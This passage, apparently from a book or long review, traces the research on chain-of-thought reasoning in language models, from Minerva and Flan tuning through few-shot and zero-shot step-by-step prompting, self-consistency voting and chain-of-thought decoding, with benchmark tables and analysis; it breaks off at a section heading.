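GSM8K and scratchpads were made for training models. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) instead tested what a model could learn from mathematics that people had written for each other. To make Minerva, they continued training Google's PaLM models to predict the next token, using a collection with 17.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and 21 billion tokens of scientific papers. They took care to preserve formulas, which ordinary cleaning of web pages tends to damage. The table gives scores for single answers, with worked examples in the prompt and no calculator.

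| Parameters | MATH: PaLM | MATH: Minerva | GSM8K: PaLM | GSM8K: Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

The largest Minerva model, with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, reached 50.3% on MATH when it wrote 64 solutions to each problem and the researchers took the most common answer. Fifteen months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had extrapolated from their own results that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Their extrapolation assumed that the training text and method would stay the same, but both turned out to matter much more than it allowed for.

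The gain on GSM8K nearly disappears for the largest model. PaLM may already have learned most of what it needed for school word problems, which have little in common with scientific papers. The largest model was also trained on only 26 billion extra tokens, compared with 164 billion for the smallest.

Lewkowycz and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter models directly on the few thousand well-chosen solutions in MATH. PaLM improved from 1.5% to as much as 5.6%. Minerva, which had already been trained on billions of tokens of mathematics, did not improve and ended at around 13%. This largely fits the imitation account, in which a model learns the same kind of lesson from a solution in a training set as from one on a web page.

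To test whether Minerva had memorized the answers, the researchers took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved most consistently and searched the mathematical web pages for similar text. They read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites with questions and solutions, but none was one of the 100 problems. The researchers also changed the wording or numbers of twenty solved problems and found that the model was not clearly more accurate on the originals. When they discarded the model's solutions that closely resembled the official ones, its accuracy held up. Twenty problems is a small sample, and this kind of search can miss a reworded problem, but none of the three checks found evidence of memorization.

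Some of Minerva's solutions clearly differ from the human ones. One MATH problem asks for the speed of a particle moving around a circle. The official solution divides the circumference by the time for one revolution, while Minerva differentiates the position and takes the length of the resulting vector. Students learn that method too, so Minerva's training data probably contained many examples of it applied to other problems, and Minerva imitated the method rather than a particular solution.

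It is harder to tell which part of the text was responsible. Minerva trained on worked problems together with proofs, definitions, research papers and forum discussions. It might have improved because it saw more worked solutions, became more fluent in mathematical notation, or knew more mathematics. The prompts also contained worked examples, so the scores can't show whether Minerva would have written steps without those examples.

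### How instruction tuning made steps a habit

Instruction tuning gave developers control over *r*, because they choose the example replies. If nearly all the replies to maths questions include working, the tuned model will nearly always show its working, with no special prompt. Tuning can do this without teaching the model any new mathematics, by making likely the step-by-step answers that the base model could already give when prompted for them. *NN Inner Monologue* lists this kind of training among the ways to bring out step-by-step answers, and gives OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example.

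Google's Flan collection, which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2022, deliberately included chain-of-thought data. Kim, Joo and colleagues reported in *The CoT Collection* (2023) that only nine of Flan's 1,836 tasks had written reasoning, among them AQuA and GSM8K, and the rest asked for direct answers.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, tested what each component contributed by leaving it out. Each time, they trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that were not in the training data. Each cell in the table gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

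| Training data | Direct answers | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full Flan collection | 26.2% / 39.3% | 33.9% / 35.2% |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 18.2% / 30.0% | 18.2% / 12.0% |
| Without tasks that swap inputs and outputs | 18.4% / 24.2% | 15.7% / 13.0% |
| Without balancing of the data sources | 15.1% / 24.3% | 13.8% / 15.4% |
| Without few-shot prompts | 27.6% / 30.8% | 18.6% / 23.3% |
| Earlier Flan collection, from 2021 | 28.1% / 28.3% | 26.0% / 26.9% |

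Leaving out the chain-of-thought data cut the few-shot score with steps from 35.2% to 12.0%. Leaving out the swapped tasks, in which a model might have to write the question that fits a given answer, lowered it almost as much. The model trained on the 2021 collection, which had no chain-of-thought prompts, did better with steps than any of the models with something left out. The test shows that the chain-of-thought data helped this mixture, but it can't show that such data has a special role or that a model needs to see written reasoning during tuning.

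The effect is clearer on questions from five chain-of-thought tasks that Longpre and colleagues tested separately. Leaving out the chain-of-thought data lowered the zero-shot score on these questions from 35.8% to 28.8%, a larger drop than any other omission caused. Scores on a set of ordinary tasks from the collection barely changed.

Nine tasks out of 1,836 were apparently too few to teach a model to write out steps reliably. Kim and colleagues found that smaller models, including Flan-T5, often wrote no reasoning even when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". To test such models with steps, the researchers had to force them to write at least eight tokens before answering. This fits the idea that a model writes out steps about as often as its training examples do, but the models' size may also explain it, since small models had done poorly with steps in other experiments.

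Kim and colleagues responded by adding 1.84 million rationales across 1,060 tasks. People could not have written that many, so the researchers wrote a few examples for each type of task and had Codex produce the rest. They gave Codex the correct answer first, because its explanations were better when it didn't also have to solve the problem. Before training on these rationales, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 34.1% on BIG-Bench Hard when it wrote steps and 37.1% when it answered directly. Afterwards, it did better with steps, scoring 38.4% compared with 36.2% for direct answers.

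By then most work on training with rationales relied on the same nine datasets, because explanations written by people are slow and expensive to collect. Zelikman and colleagues also argued that people do not reason in the words a model would naturally use, so the model has to learn an unfamiliar style along with the content. They added that annotators can only explain problems they can solve, which leaves no obvious way to train a model on harder ones. To get past that limit, researchers began to train models on solutions the models had generated themselves, keeping the ones that reached the right answer.

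## Prompting with worked examples

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google published a way to get step-by-step answers without training a model on solutions or guiding it through a conversation. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, added a new problem and let the model continue. They could use the same worked solutions with thousands of problems and compare the model's score with its score when the prompt had no steps.

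### Eight solved problems

Wei and colleagues wrote solutions to eight short word problems by hand. Each solution was a few plain sentences that ended with "The answer is" and a number. The prompt listed the eight problems with their solutions, then gave a new problem and a label marking the start of its answer. The model continued from there by greedy decoding. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the model with the same eight problems and only their answers.

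The table shows both prompts cut down to one example, using the problems with which the paper illustrates the method.

| Part of the text | Prompt for a direct answer | Prompt for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problem | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | The same |
| Its solution | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11, so 11 |
| New problem | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have? | The same |
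| Model's continuation | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9, so 9 (right) |

On the imitation account, eight solutions with working push *s*, the probability that the model writes steps, close to 1.

Wei and colleagues used the same eight examples for four collections of word problems and did not tune the wording. These are their scores on GSM8K, the school problems from Cobbe and colleagues. LaMDA is a Google model trained largely on web pages and dialogue.

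| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
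| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM's score rose from 17.9% to 56.9% without a calculator. (Lewkowycz and colleagues report 56.5% for the same model, a difference of about five problems out of 1,319.) When the researchers had a Python program redo the arithmetic in the model's equations, the score rose only to 58.6%, so most of the remaining errors were not arithmetic mistakes. The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had trained on about 7,500 solutions and paired with a second model trained to rank its attempts.

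Steps helped most when a problem needed several of them. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, an easier collection, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without steps in the prompt's examples. On the multi-step problems in the same collection, steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Steps also helped on some tasks without arithmetic, such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, where the model's score rose from 80.5% to 95.4%.

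The researchers also read 100 of LaMDA's solutions to GSM8K problems. Of the 50 with correct answers, all but one or two reached them by sound reasoning. In one problem where the reasoning failed, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many stay outside. The model worked out that 12 were in the cave and gave that as its answer, which happened to be right. Of the 50 solutions with wrong answers, 23 needed only a small repair, such as adding a missing step or correcting the arithmetic in 3 × 25 × 8 = 300. In most of the other 27, the model had misunderstood the problem.

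### How large a model had to be

Wei and colleagues concluded that only models of roughly 100 billion parameters gained from the method. Most models under 10 billion did worse with steps than without. But the table doesn't show a clear size threshold, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score. On the multi-step MAWPS problems, even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM improved, from 4.2% to 15.8%. The size a model needed to benefit evidently depended on the model family and how hard the problems were.

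Small models wrote fluent steps that made little sense, and sometimes never reached an answer. On a problem about how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

Much smaller models now benefit from writing out steps, as Kim and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did slightly in 2023. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave short worked examples to the 8-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, and it solved 77.0% of GSM8K. That is 20 points more than PaLM 540B, which is nearly 70 times as large. Wei and colleagues had warned that model size tends to correlate with other factors, such as the amount of computation used in training. The later results suggest that size was partly a stand-in for how much a model had learned.

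### Equations, dots and late explanations

When the examples include steps, the model writes down an equation and produces more tokens before answering, and its prompt contains more text about solving problems. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with three altered prompts. The scores below are for LaMDA 137B.

| What the examples contain | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
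| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

A prompt with bare equations gave about half the gain of one with sentences on MAWPS, and none on GSM8K, where the wording is harder to turn into an equation in one step. This suggests that the benefit didn't come only from writing down the right equation. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. With the equation prompt, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, taking a percentage of the minutes instead of the points. (The equation equals 9, which by coincidence is the right total.) With the sentence prompt, it first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added the two scores.

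The examples with dots tested whether extra tokens help regardless of what they contain. Each example had a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, so the network ran more times before answering but had no written steps to use. The models did no better than when they answered directly. This shows that not just any filler would work for these models. It doesn't rule out a role for extra computation, because the models had never learned to use dots and the rows were much shorter than a normal trace.

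In the last variation, the examples gave the answer first and the steps afterwards. The prompt still contained all the reasoning, which might have helped the model use relevant knowledge, but the model had to answer before writing any steps of its own. Its score fell back to the level it reached when answering directly. The model therefore had to write its own steps before the answer to benefit from the worked solutions in the prompt.

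### Taking the most common answer

Wei and colleagues had the model write one solution to each problem. Two months later, Xuezhi Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the same prompts but sampled many solutions and took the most common final answer. If the *m* sampled traces end in the answers *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the method returns

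$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y)$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if trace *i* ends in *y* and 0 otherwise. The traces don't affect the vote except through their final answers.

The vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability over all the traces the model might write. Greedy decoding produces only one trace, which may end in a different answer. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's greedy trace subtracted only the 20 and got 40. One sampled trace calculated 60 − 20 − 15 and another calculated 45 − 20, both reaching the correct answer, 25.

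Suppose the greedy trace has a probability of 20% and gives the wrong answer, 40, while nine other traces with a probability of 5% each give the right answer, 25. The remaining 35% is spread over many other wrong answers. Greedy decoding would then return 40. If we sampled 40 traces instead, about 18 would give 25 and about 8 would give 40, so the vote would return 25, even though fewer than half of the traces are right.

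With 40 samples per problem, PaLM 540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, and Codex from 60.1% to 78.0%. Most of the gain usually came from the first 5 or 10 samples. In a test on an earlier version of Codex, picking the single trace with the highest model probability helped much less. The model was also more often right when more of its traces agreed, so the size of the majority gives a rough measure of confidence.

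Voting works only when software can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but not for essays. It also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and drawing more samples then makes that answer more likely to win. Still, voting raised PaLM's score by 18 points with no extra training or new information in the prompt. The model must already have given correct solutions substantial probability on problems it got wrong under greedy decoding.

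### Examples with faulty reasoning

The style of the examples mattered fairly little for arithmetic. When two of Wei's co-authors independently wrote solutions to the eight problems, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 14.3% with the original set. With examples by the crowd workers who had written GSM8K's solutions, it scored just under 13%. All of these scores were at least roughly double what LaMDA scored when it answered directly.

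Boshi Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether the reasoning in the examples had to make sense. In one of the eight problems, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The researchers replaced it with steps that reach the same answer without justifying it: the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, so they had 45 − 6 = 39 left. The 6 does not appear in the problem or follow from the earlier steps.

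They rewrote all eight solutions this way. In other versions they scrambled the order of the steps, or used steps about something unrelated, such as how long Patricia's hair needs to be. The table gives accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems. The two davinci models are instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, and Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning on the Flan collection, which includes GSM8K solutions.

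| Examples in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Scrambled steps | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Steps about something else | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

Boshi Wang and colleagues write that invalid examples kept 80–90% of the performance, a figure that compares the scores themselves. Text-davinci-002 kept 73% of the gain over direct answers, PaLM 76% and text-davinci-003 92%.

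When text-davinci-002 reached the right answer after reading examples with invalid reasoning, its own steps were nearly always sound. This suggests that it wasn't learning how to reason from the prompt, since such examples should have taught it to reason badly. Examples whose steps were unrelated to the question did far more damage. The researchers read 20 of the step-by-step answers produced with these examples, and 15 strayed from the question. Many returned to the same subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which the researchers suspected were common in the mathematical part of the training text. Without examples that tied the steps to the question, the model may have fallen back on the most typical word problems from its training.

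Valid reasoning did make some difference. The model text-davinci-002 solved 134 problems only with the valid examples and 62 only with the invalid ones. Even in the invalid examples, every equation is correct as arithmetic, and all but one example ends in the right answer. They still showed the model how to take numbers from a question, calculate with them one step at a time and finish with a number.

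Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, changed other parts of the examples, including the arithmetic. PaLM 62B solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems with direct answers and 27.4% with normal examples. It solved 24.4% when the examples contained false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, and 25.7% when Greek letters replaced every number, which left no arithmetic in the examples. When the examples contained equations without any words, it solved 10.0%, about the same as with direct answers. They concluded that the steps in the examples mainly show the model which things from the question to carry into its answer, and do less to show it how to solve the problem.

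Errors in the examples greatly reduced accuracy on another of their tasks, judging whether sentences about sport were plausible. In a normal example, the reasoning is that Jamal Murray is a basketball player and that being "perfect from the line" is part of basketball. When the examples named the wrong sport for the activity, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, well below the 71.1% for direct answers and slightly below guessing. The solution in this task is two facts and a comparison, so an example with a false fact demonstrates a different rule for reaching the answer.

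### Selecting a skill or teaching one

Boshi Wang and colleagues inferred that the models had learned to reason during pretraining, and that the examples mainly brought this out. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a distinction that helps test this. A model may use the examples only to recognize a task it already knows, or it may learn something new from them, such as a rule for labelling sentences. In the paper's classification experiments, learning improved with both larger models and more examples, while recognition improved with neither.

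If examples only help a model recognize that it should write out steps, a model that already does so should not need them. Flan-PaLM fits this prediction, because none of the corrupted prompts hurt it. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found much the same in newer instruction-tuned models. They told every model to reason step by step. Adding eight worked examples generally did not help the stronger models, such as most of the Qwen2.5 series, and replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" made little difference. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, still gained from the examples.

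Cheng and colleagues also found that some of the apparent benefit of examples came from the scoring. The usual software for GSM8K takes the last number in a reply as the answer, so it often marked correct replies wrong when the model boxed its answer as instructed and then kept writing. Worked examples taught the models a layout that the software could read. Once the researchers corrected the software, the prompt without examples did best.

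Yang and colleagues found further support for recognition. They gave base models examples from other tasks, such as coin flips or sport, and then asked GSM8K questions. The models copied the examples' connecting words, like "so" and "therefore", but still wrote mathematical steps suited to the question. Some of these mismatched prompts worked nearly as well as mathematical examples. This seems to conflict with the damage done by the solution about Patricia's hair. A plausible explanation is that the coin-flip solutions answered the questions above them, whereas the hair solution followed a question about chocolates and so showed the model how to ignore the question.

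However, the same study contains the strongest evidence that models also learn from the examples. Yang and colleagues corrupted examples by swapping operations such as plus and minus while keeping the right answer, or by keeping the steps and changing the answer. With four or five examples, this made little difference, in line with the earlier studies. With 40, either kind of corruption cut accuracy on GSM8K and on questions about dates by about half. In a task about whether a coin still shows heads, they swapped "yes" and "no" in the examples' answers. As they added more of these examples, the models, even one with 8 billion parameters, increasingly gave the opposite of the right answer. So the tests with eight examples show that a few errors don't outweigh what a model learned in training, but they don't show that the model ignores the examples' content.

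Examples can also change how a model approaches a problem. Yang and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B long traces from reasoning models as examples. Its average reply to GSM8K questions grew from 92 tokens to 364, and its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 45.7%. Cheng and colleagues had much less success with examples from DeepSeek-R1, but they used instruction-tuned Qwen models that already did well without examples. A model can also copy an unsuitable method. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was given a problem about the digits 1 to 8 and copied the method from an example that used the same digits for a different purpose.

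Some of Wei and colleagues' tasks were probably so unfamiliar that the model had to get the method from the examples. One was to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". PaLM 540B got 7.6% right when it answered directly and nearly 100% when given examples that named each last letter in turn. Although the examples all had two words, it also got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right. The model could already pick out letters and join them, and it got the order of the steps from the examples. In another task, reversing a list of five items, two of the authors could not write examples that worked, while a third wrote a set with which the model solved the task perfectly. All three sets should have worked about equally well if they had only prompted the model to write out steps.

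For school word problems, a few examples mostly select a skill the model already has and a layout for the answer. For less familiar tasks, they can also supply a procedure, as long as the model can carry out each step. Either way, the model must already be fairly capable. In preliminary tests, Boshi Wang and colleagues found that worked examples gave the original 2020 GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, little advantage over direct answers. PaLM's score more than doubled with worked examples, although it had no instruction tuning either. AI Dungeon players had therefore been getting step-by-step sums from a model that would have gained little from the same technique on harder problems.

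## Step-by-step answers without worked examples

If worked examples mostly prompt a model to write out steps, a much shorter prompt might have the same effect. In May 2022, four months after Wei and colleagues published their method, Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding one sentence to the prompt was often enough.

### "Let's think step by step"

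Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting runs the model twice on each problem. The first prompt is the question followed by "A: Let's think step by step." The model continues by greedy decoding and usually writes out its reasoning in steps. The software then appends "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", runs the model again and takes the first number it writes. The second run is necessary because the prompt contains no examples of how to lay out a final answer.

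In one of their problems, Joe throws 25 punches a minute for five three-minute rounds, and the model has to find the total. In the first run, the model worked out that 3 × 25 is 75 and 5 × 75 is 375. In the second, it only had to write 375.

For comparison, Kojima and colleagues got direct answers by ending the prompt with "The answer (arabic numerals) is" and again taking the first number. They tested the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step word problems. The last column gives scores for PaLM 540B, and the scores in the rows with examples come from Wei and colleagues.

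| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K | GSM8K, PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 17.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer, eight examples | 33.8% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Steps, eight worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% | 56.9% |

The added sentence was the same for every problem and contained no mathematics, but it raised scores far more than eight solved problems without steps did. Worked examples that showed the steps still did better. One reason may be that they show the model where to stop. In one MultiArith problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after a ride, and the model must find what the ride cost. With the added sentence, the model found the right answer, 81 dollars, but then subtracted it from the price of all 13 tickets and answered 36. According to the appendix to *Large Language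 Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, an unnecessary step like this caused 5 of the 50 wrong answers that the researchers read, compared with 1 of 42 with worked examples.

### Other phrasings

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith, including some that discouraged reasoning and some unrelated to it. These are eleven of them.

| Text at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
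| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

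Reynolds and McDonell had recommended the third sentence in 2021 without measuring its effect. The word "First," did almost as well as the best sentence, although it isn't an instruction. It probably works because the model would have learned from its training text that an answer beginning with "First," is unlikely to continue with a bare number.

The irrelevant sentences left accuracy at or slightly below the 17.7% for direct answers, so extra words alone didn't help. The low score for the request to reach an incorrect answer is harder to interpret, because a model that followed it perfectly would write out steps and still score zero.

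The wording used to get the direct answer can matter just as much. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% after "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% after "The answer is". When it wrote out steps first, it scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two wordings, respectively. Steps therefore appeared to raise the score by 42 points with the first wording and lower it by 2 with the second. Guessing yes or no would get about half of the questions right, so many of the direct answers to the first wording probably weren't a plain yes or no.

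### The original GPT-3

The jump from 17.7% to 78.7% came from a model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 and an earlier instruction-tuned version, text-davinci-001, on MultiArith.

| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.3% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
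| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |
| PaLM 540B | 25.5% | 66.1% | not reported |

The sentence drew useful steps from the 2020 model, but the model still failed on four in five problems. Worked examples helped it much more. Boshi Wang and colleagues had seen little gain from examples with the same model, but they tested it on GSM8K, which is much harder than MultiArith. The three smaller versions of the original GPT-3 stayed below 3% with or without the sentence.

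Most of the 78.7% therefore depended on something OpenAI changed after the original GPT-3. Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that little was public about the training data. They noted that the published description of InstructGPT's data does not suggest OpenAI designed it for multi-step reasoning.

PaLM 540B is better evidence about pretraining because it had no instruction tuning, and the sentence still raised its score by about 41 points on MultiArith and 30 on GSM8K. Weaker base models seem to need more help than one sentence gives. The sentence raised PaLM 62B from 7.0% to 10.5% on GSM8K, while worked examples tripled its score.

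### Branching on the first token

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) tested whether base models would write steps without even a one-sentence hint. The prompt contained only the question, with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it.

With this prompt, greedy decoding usually gives a direct answer. Wang and Zhou also started replies with each of the next nine most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily, which gave ten replies per question. They called this method chain-of-thought decoding.

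One GSM8K problem is to find the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs 5 dollars and every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct answer is 64 dollars. The table shows some of the replies from the base version of Google's PaLM 2 Large.

| Rank of the first token | Reply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | $60.00 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | A sentence giving $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 16 × 5 = 80, 8 × 5 = 40, 40 × 0.4 = 16, 80 − 16 = 64 | 0.994 |

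The last column is the measure Wang and Zhou used to choose among the ten replies. For each token *t* in the final answer *A*, they took the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices, then averaged the gaps:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left[\,p(\text{first choice at } t) - p(\text{second choice at } t)\,\right]$$

If the model's two leading candidates for a token have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.37, the gap is only 0.03, and the choice between them is close to a guess. After "80 − 16 =", the model gives one number a probability close to 1. In the first 100 GSM8K problems, the reply with the most confident answer contained steps 88% of the time. Choosing that reply got 72% of the problems right, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 37% for choosing the reply with the highest overall probability. A majority vote would have failed on the glasses problem,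 because the most common answer was 60, which is wrong.

A high Δ is a sign that the model wrote steps, but the steps may be wrong, since a model can be just as confident in an answer that follows from a mistake.

The method worked well on the full GSM8K test, as the table shows for two base models. The last column gives results for greedy decoding with the sentence from Kojima and colleagues.

| Base model | Greedy | Vote over 10 ordinary samples | Chain-of-thought decoding | "Let's think step by step" |
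|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 12.9% | 25.1% | 17.5% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 34.8% | 40.6% | 63.2% | 75.1% |

These base models could already write useful steps, but they gave the opening words of a trace too little probability for greedy decoding to select them. The earlier calculation with *r* and *s* predicts this for a model whose training text mostly gives answers without steps. Ordinary sampling helped little because it rarely picked those opening words either.

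The instruction-tuned PaLM 2 Large scored 67.8%, only slightly more than the base model with chain-of-thought decoding. Trying more first tokens also made less difference for instruction-tuned models, which suggests that after tuning, the top-ranked first token usually led to a step-by-step answer. But the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B still answered some questions directly, and chain-of-thought decoding raised its GSM8K score from 31.2% to 38.2%.

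Chain-of-thought decoding uncovered hidden traces mostly for short problems. On coin-flip questions, it raised PaLM 2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% after two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% after four. Wang and Zhou found that the model could produce correct traces for problems of one or two steps but began to struggle at three. In long arithmetic expressions, it tended to calculate from left to right and ignore the order of operations. They concluded that on artificial tasks like these, worked examples do more to teach the model a method. This fits the results on joining last letters.

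Chain-of-thought decoding takes about ten times as much computation as a single reply, and it works only when software can locate the answer in the text. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) extends it to questions with free-form answers. PaLM 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, so their training text could have included some reasoning steps written by other models. Their results are therefore a slightly less clean test of what models learn from human writing than results from GPT-3 would be.

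### Steps that nobody asked for

By 2023, chat models often wrote out steps without any special prompt. In *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that telling ChatGPT to think step by step no longer helped with arithmetic problems, although it still helped on some other reasoning tasks. On the arithmetic problems, they report, ChatGPT usually did best without the instruction and could write steps anyway.

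*How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) tested ChatGPT with different prompts. With the prompt "Calculate:", ChatGPT answered easy sums directly but wrote out steps for long expressions, and it got 74% of all the problems right. When asked to solve each problem step by step, it got 66% right. On long expressions, its score fell only from 68% to 64%, but both prompts produced steps there, so that comparison is weak evidence about whether steps help.

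Developers had encouraged step-by-step answers through further training. Sprague, Yin and colleagues write in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that models like ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem.

It is hard to stop models from answering step by step. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, most of which have a reasoning mode that users can turn off. With that mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote at least one explicit step of inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Steps were less common for multiple-choice questions and least common for yes-or-no questions.

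Models only sometimes followed strict instructions to give just the answer. On open-ended questions, these instructions raised the share of answer-only replies from almost zero to about 40%, averaged across five models. Average accuracy fell by about 15 points. This suggests that the unrequested steps had been helping, though the strict instructions might have lowered accuracy in other ways.

### Requested and forced answers

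Researchers measure what steps add by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy when it writes steps. This works only if the direct answers contain no steps. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (November 2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing had stopped the model from writing steps when it was supposed to answer directly.

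They then ran 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. The tests included GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and the problems with numerical answers in MATH-500, a selection from MATH. Each model answered every question in three ways:

- With steps, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".
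- For a *requested* direct answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without working, but the model could write as much as it liked.
- For a *forced* direct answer, the software wrote the opening of the answer for the model, a technique called prefilling, and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens.

Requested answers of more than 16 tokens counted as long. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

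Reply length depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Almost every GSM8K reply was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it told the models not to show any working "under any circumstances".

Not all of these long answers contained reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had another language model read a sample of 2,525 requested answers and look for any step that the question had not stated. It found one in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% of those on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of short answers. Most of the other long answers only added text such as a restatement of the question. Roughly 27% of all requested "direct" answers on GSM8K therefore contained written reasoning (0.43 × 0.63).

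Many of the newer models in the panel had been through reinforcement learning for their reasoning mode, which might have strengthened the habit, but non-reasoning models have it too. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released two months before o1, gave long requested answers to 27% of GSM8K questions. The 70-billion-parameter version, which Ariel and colleagues tested separately, did so for 41%.

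### Why the measured gain comes out too small

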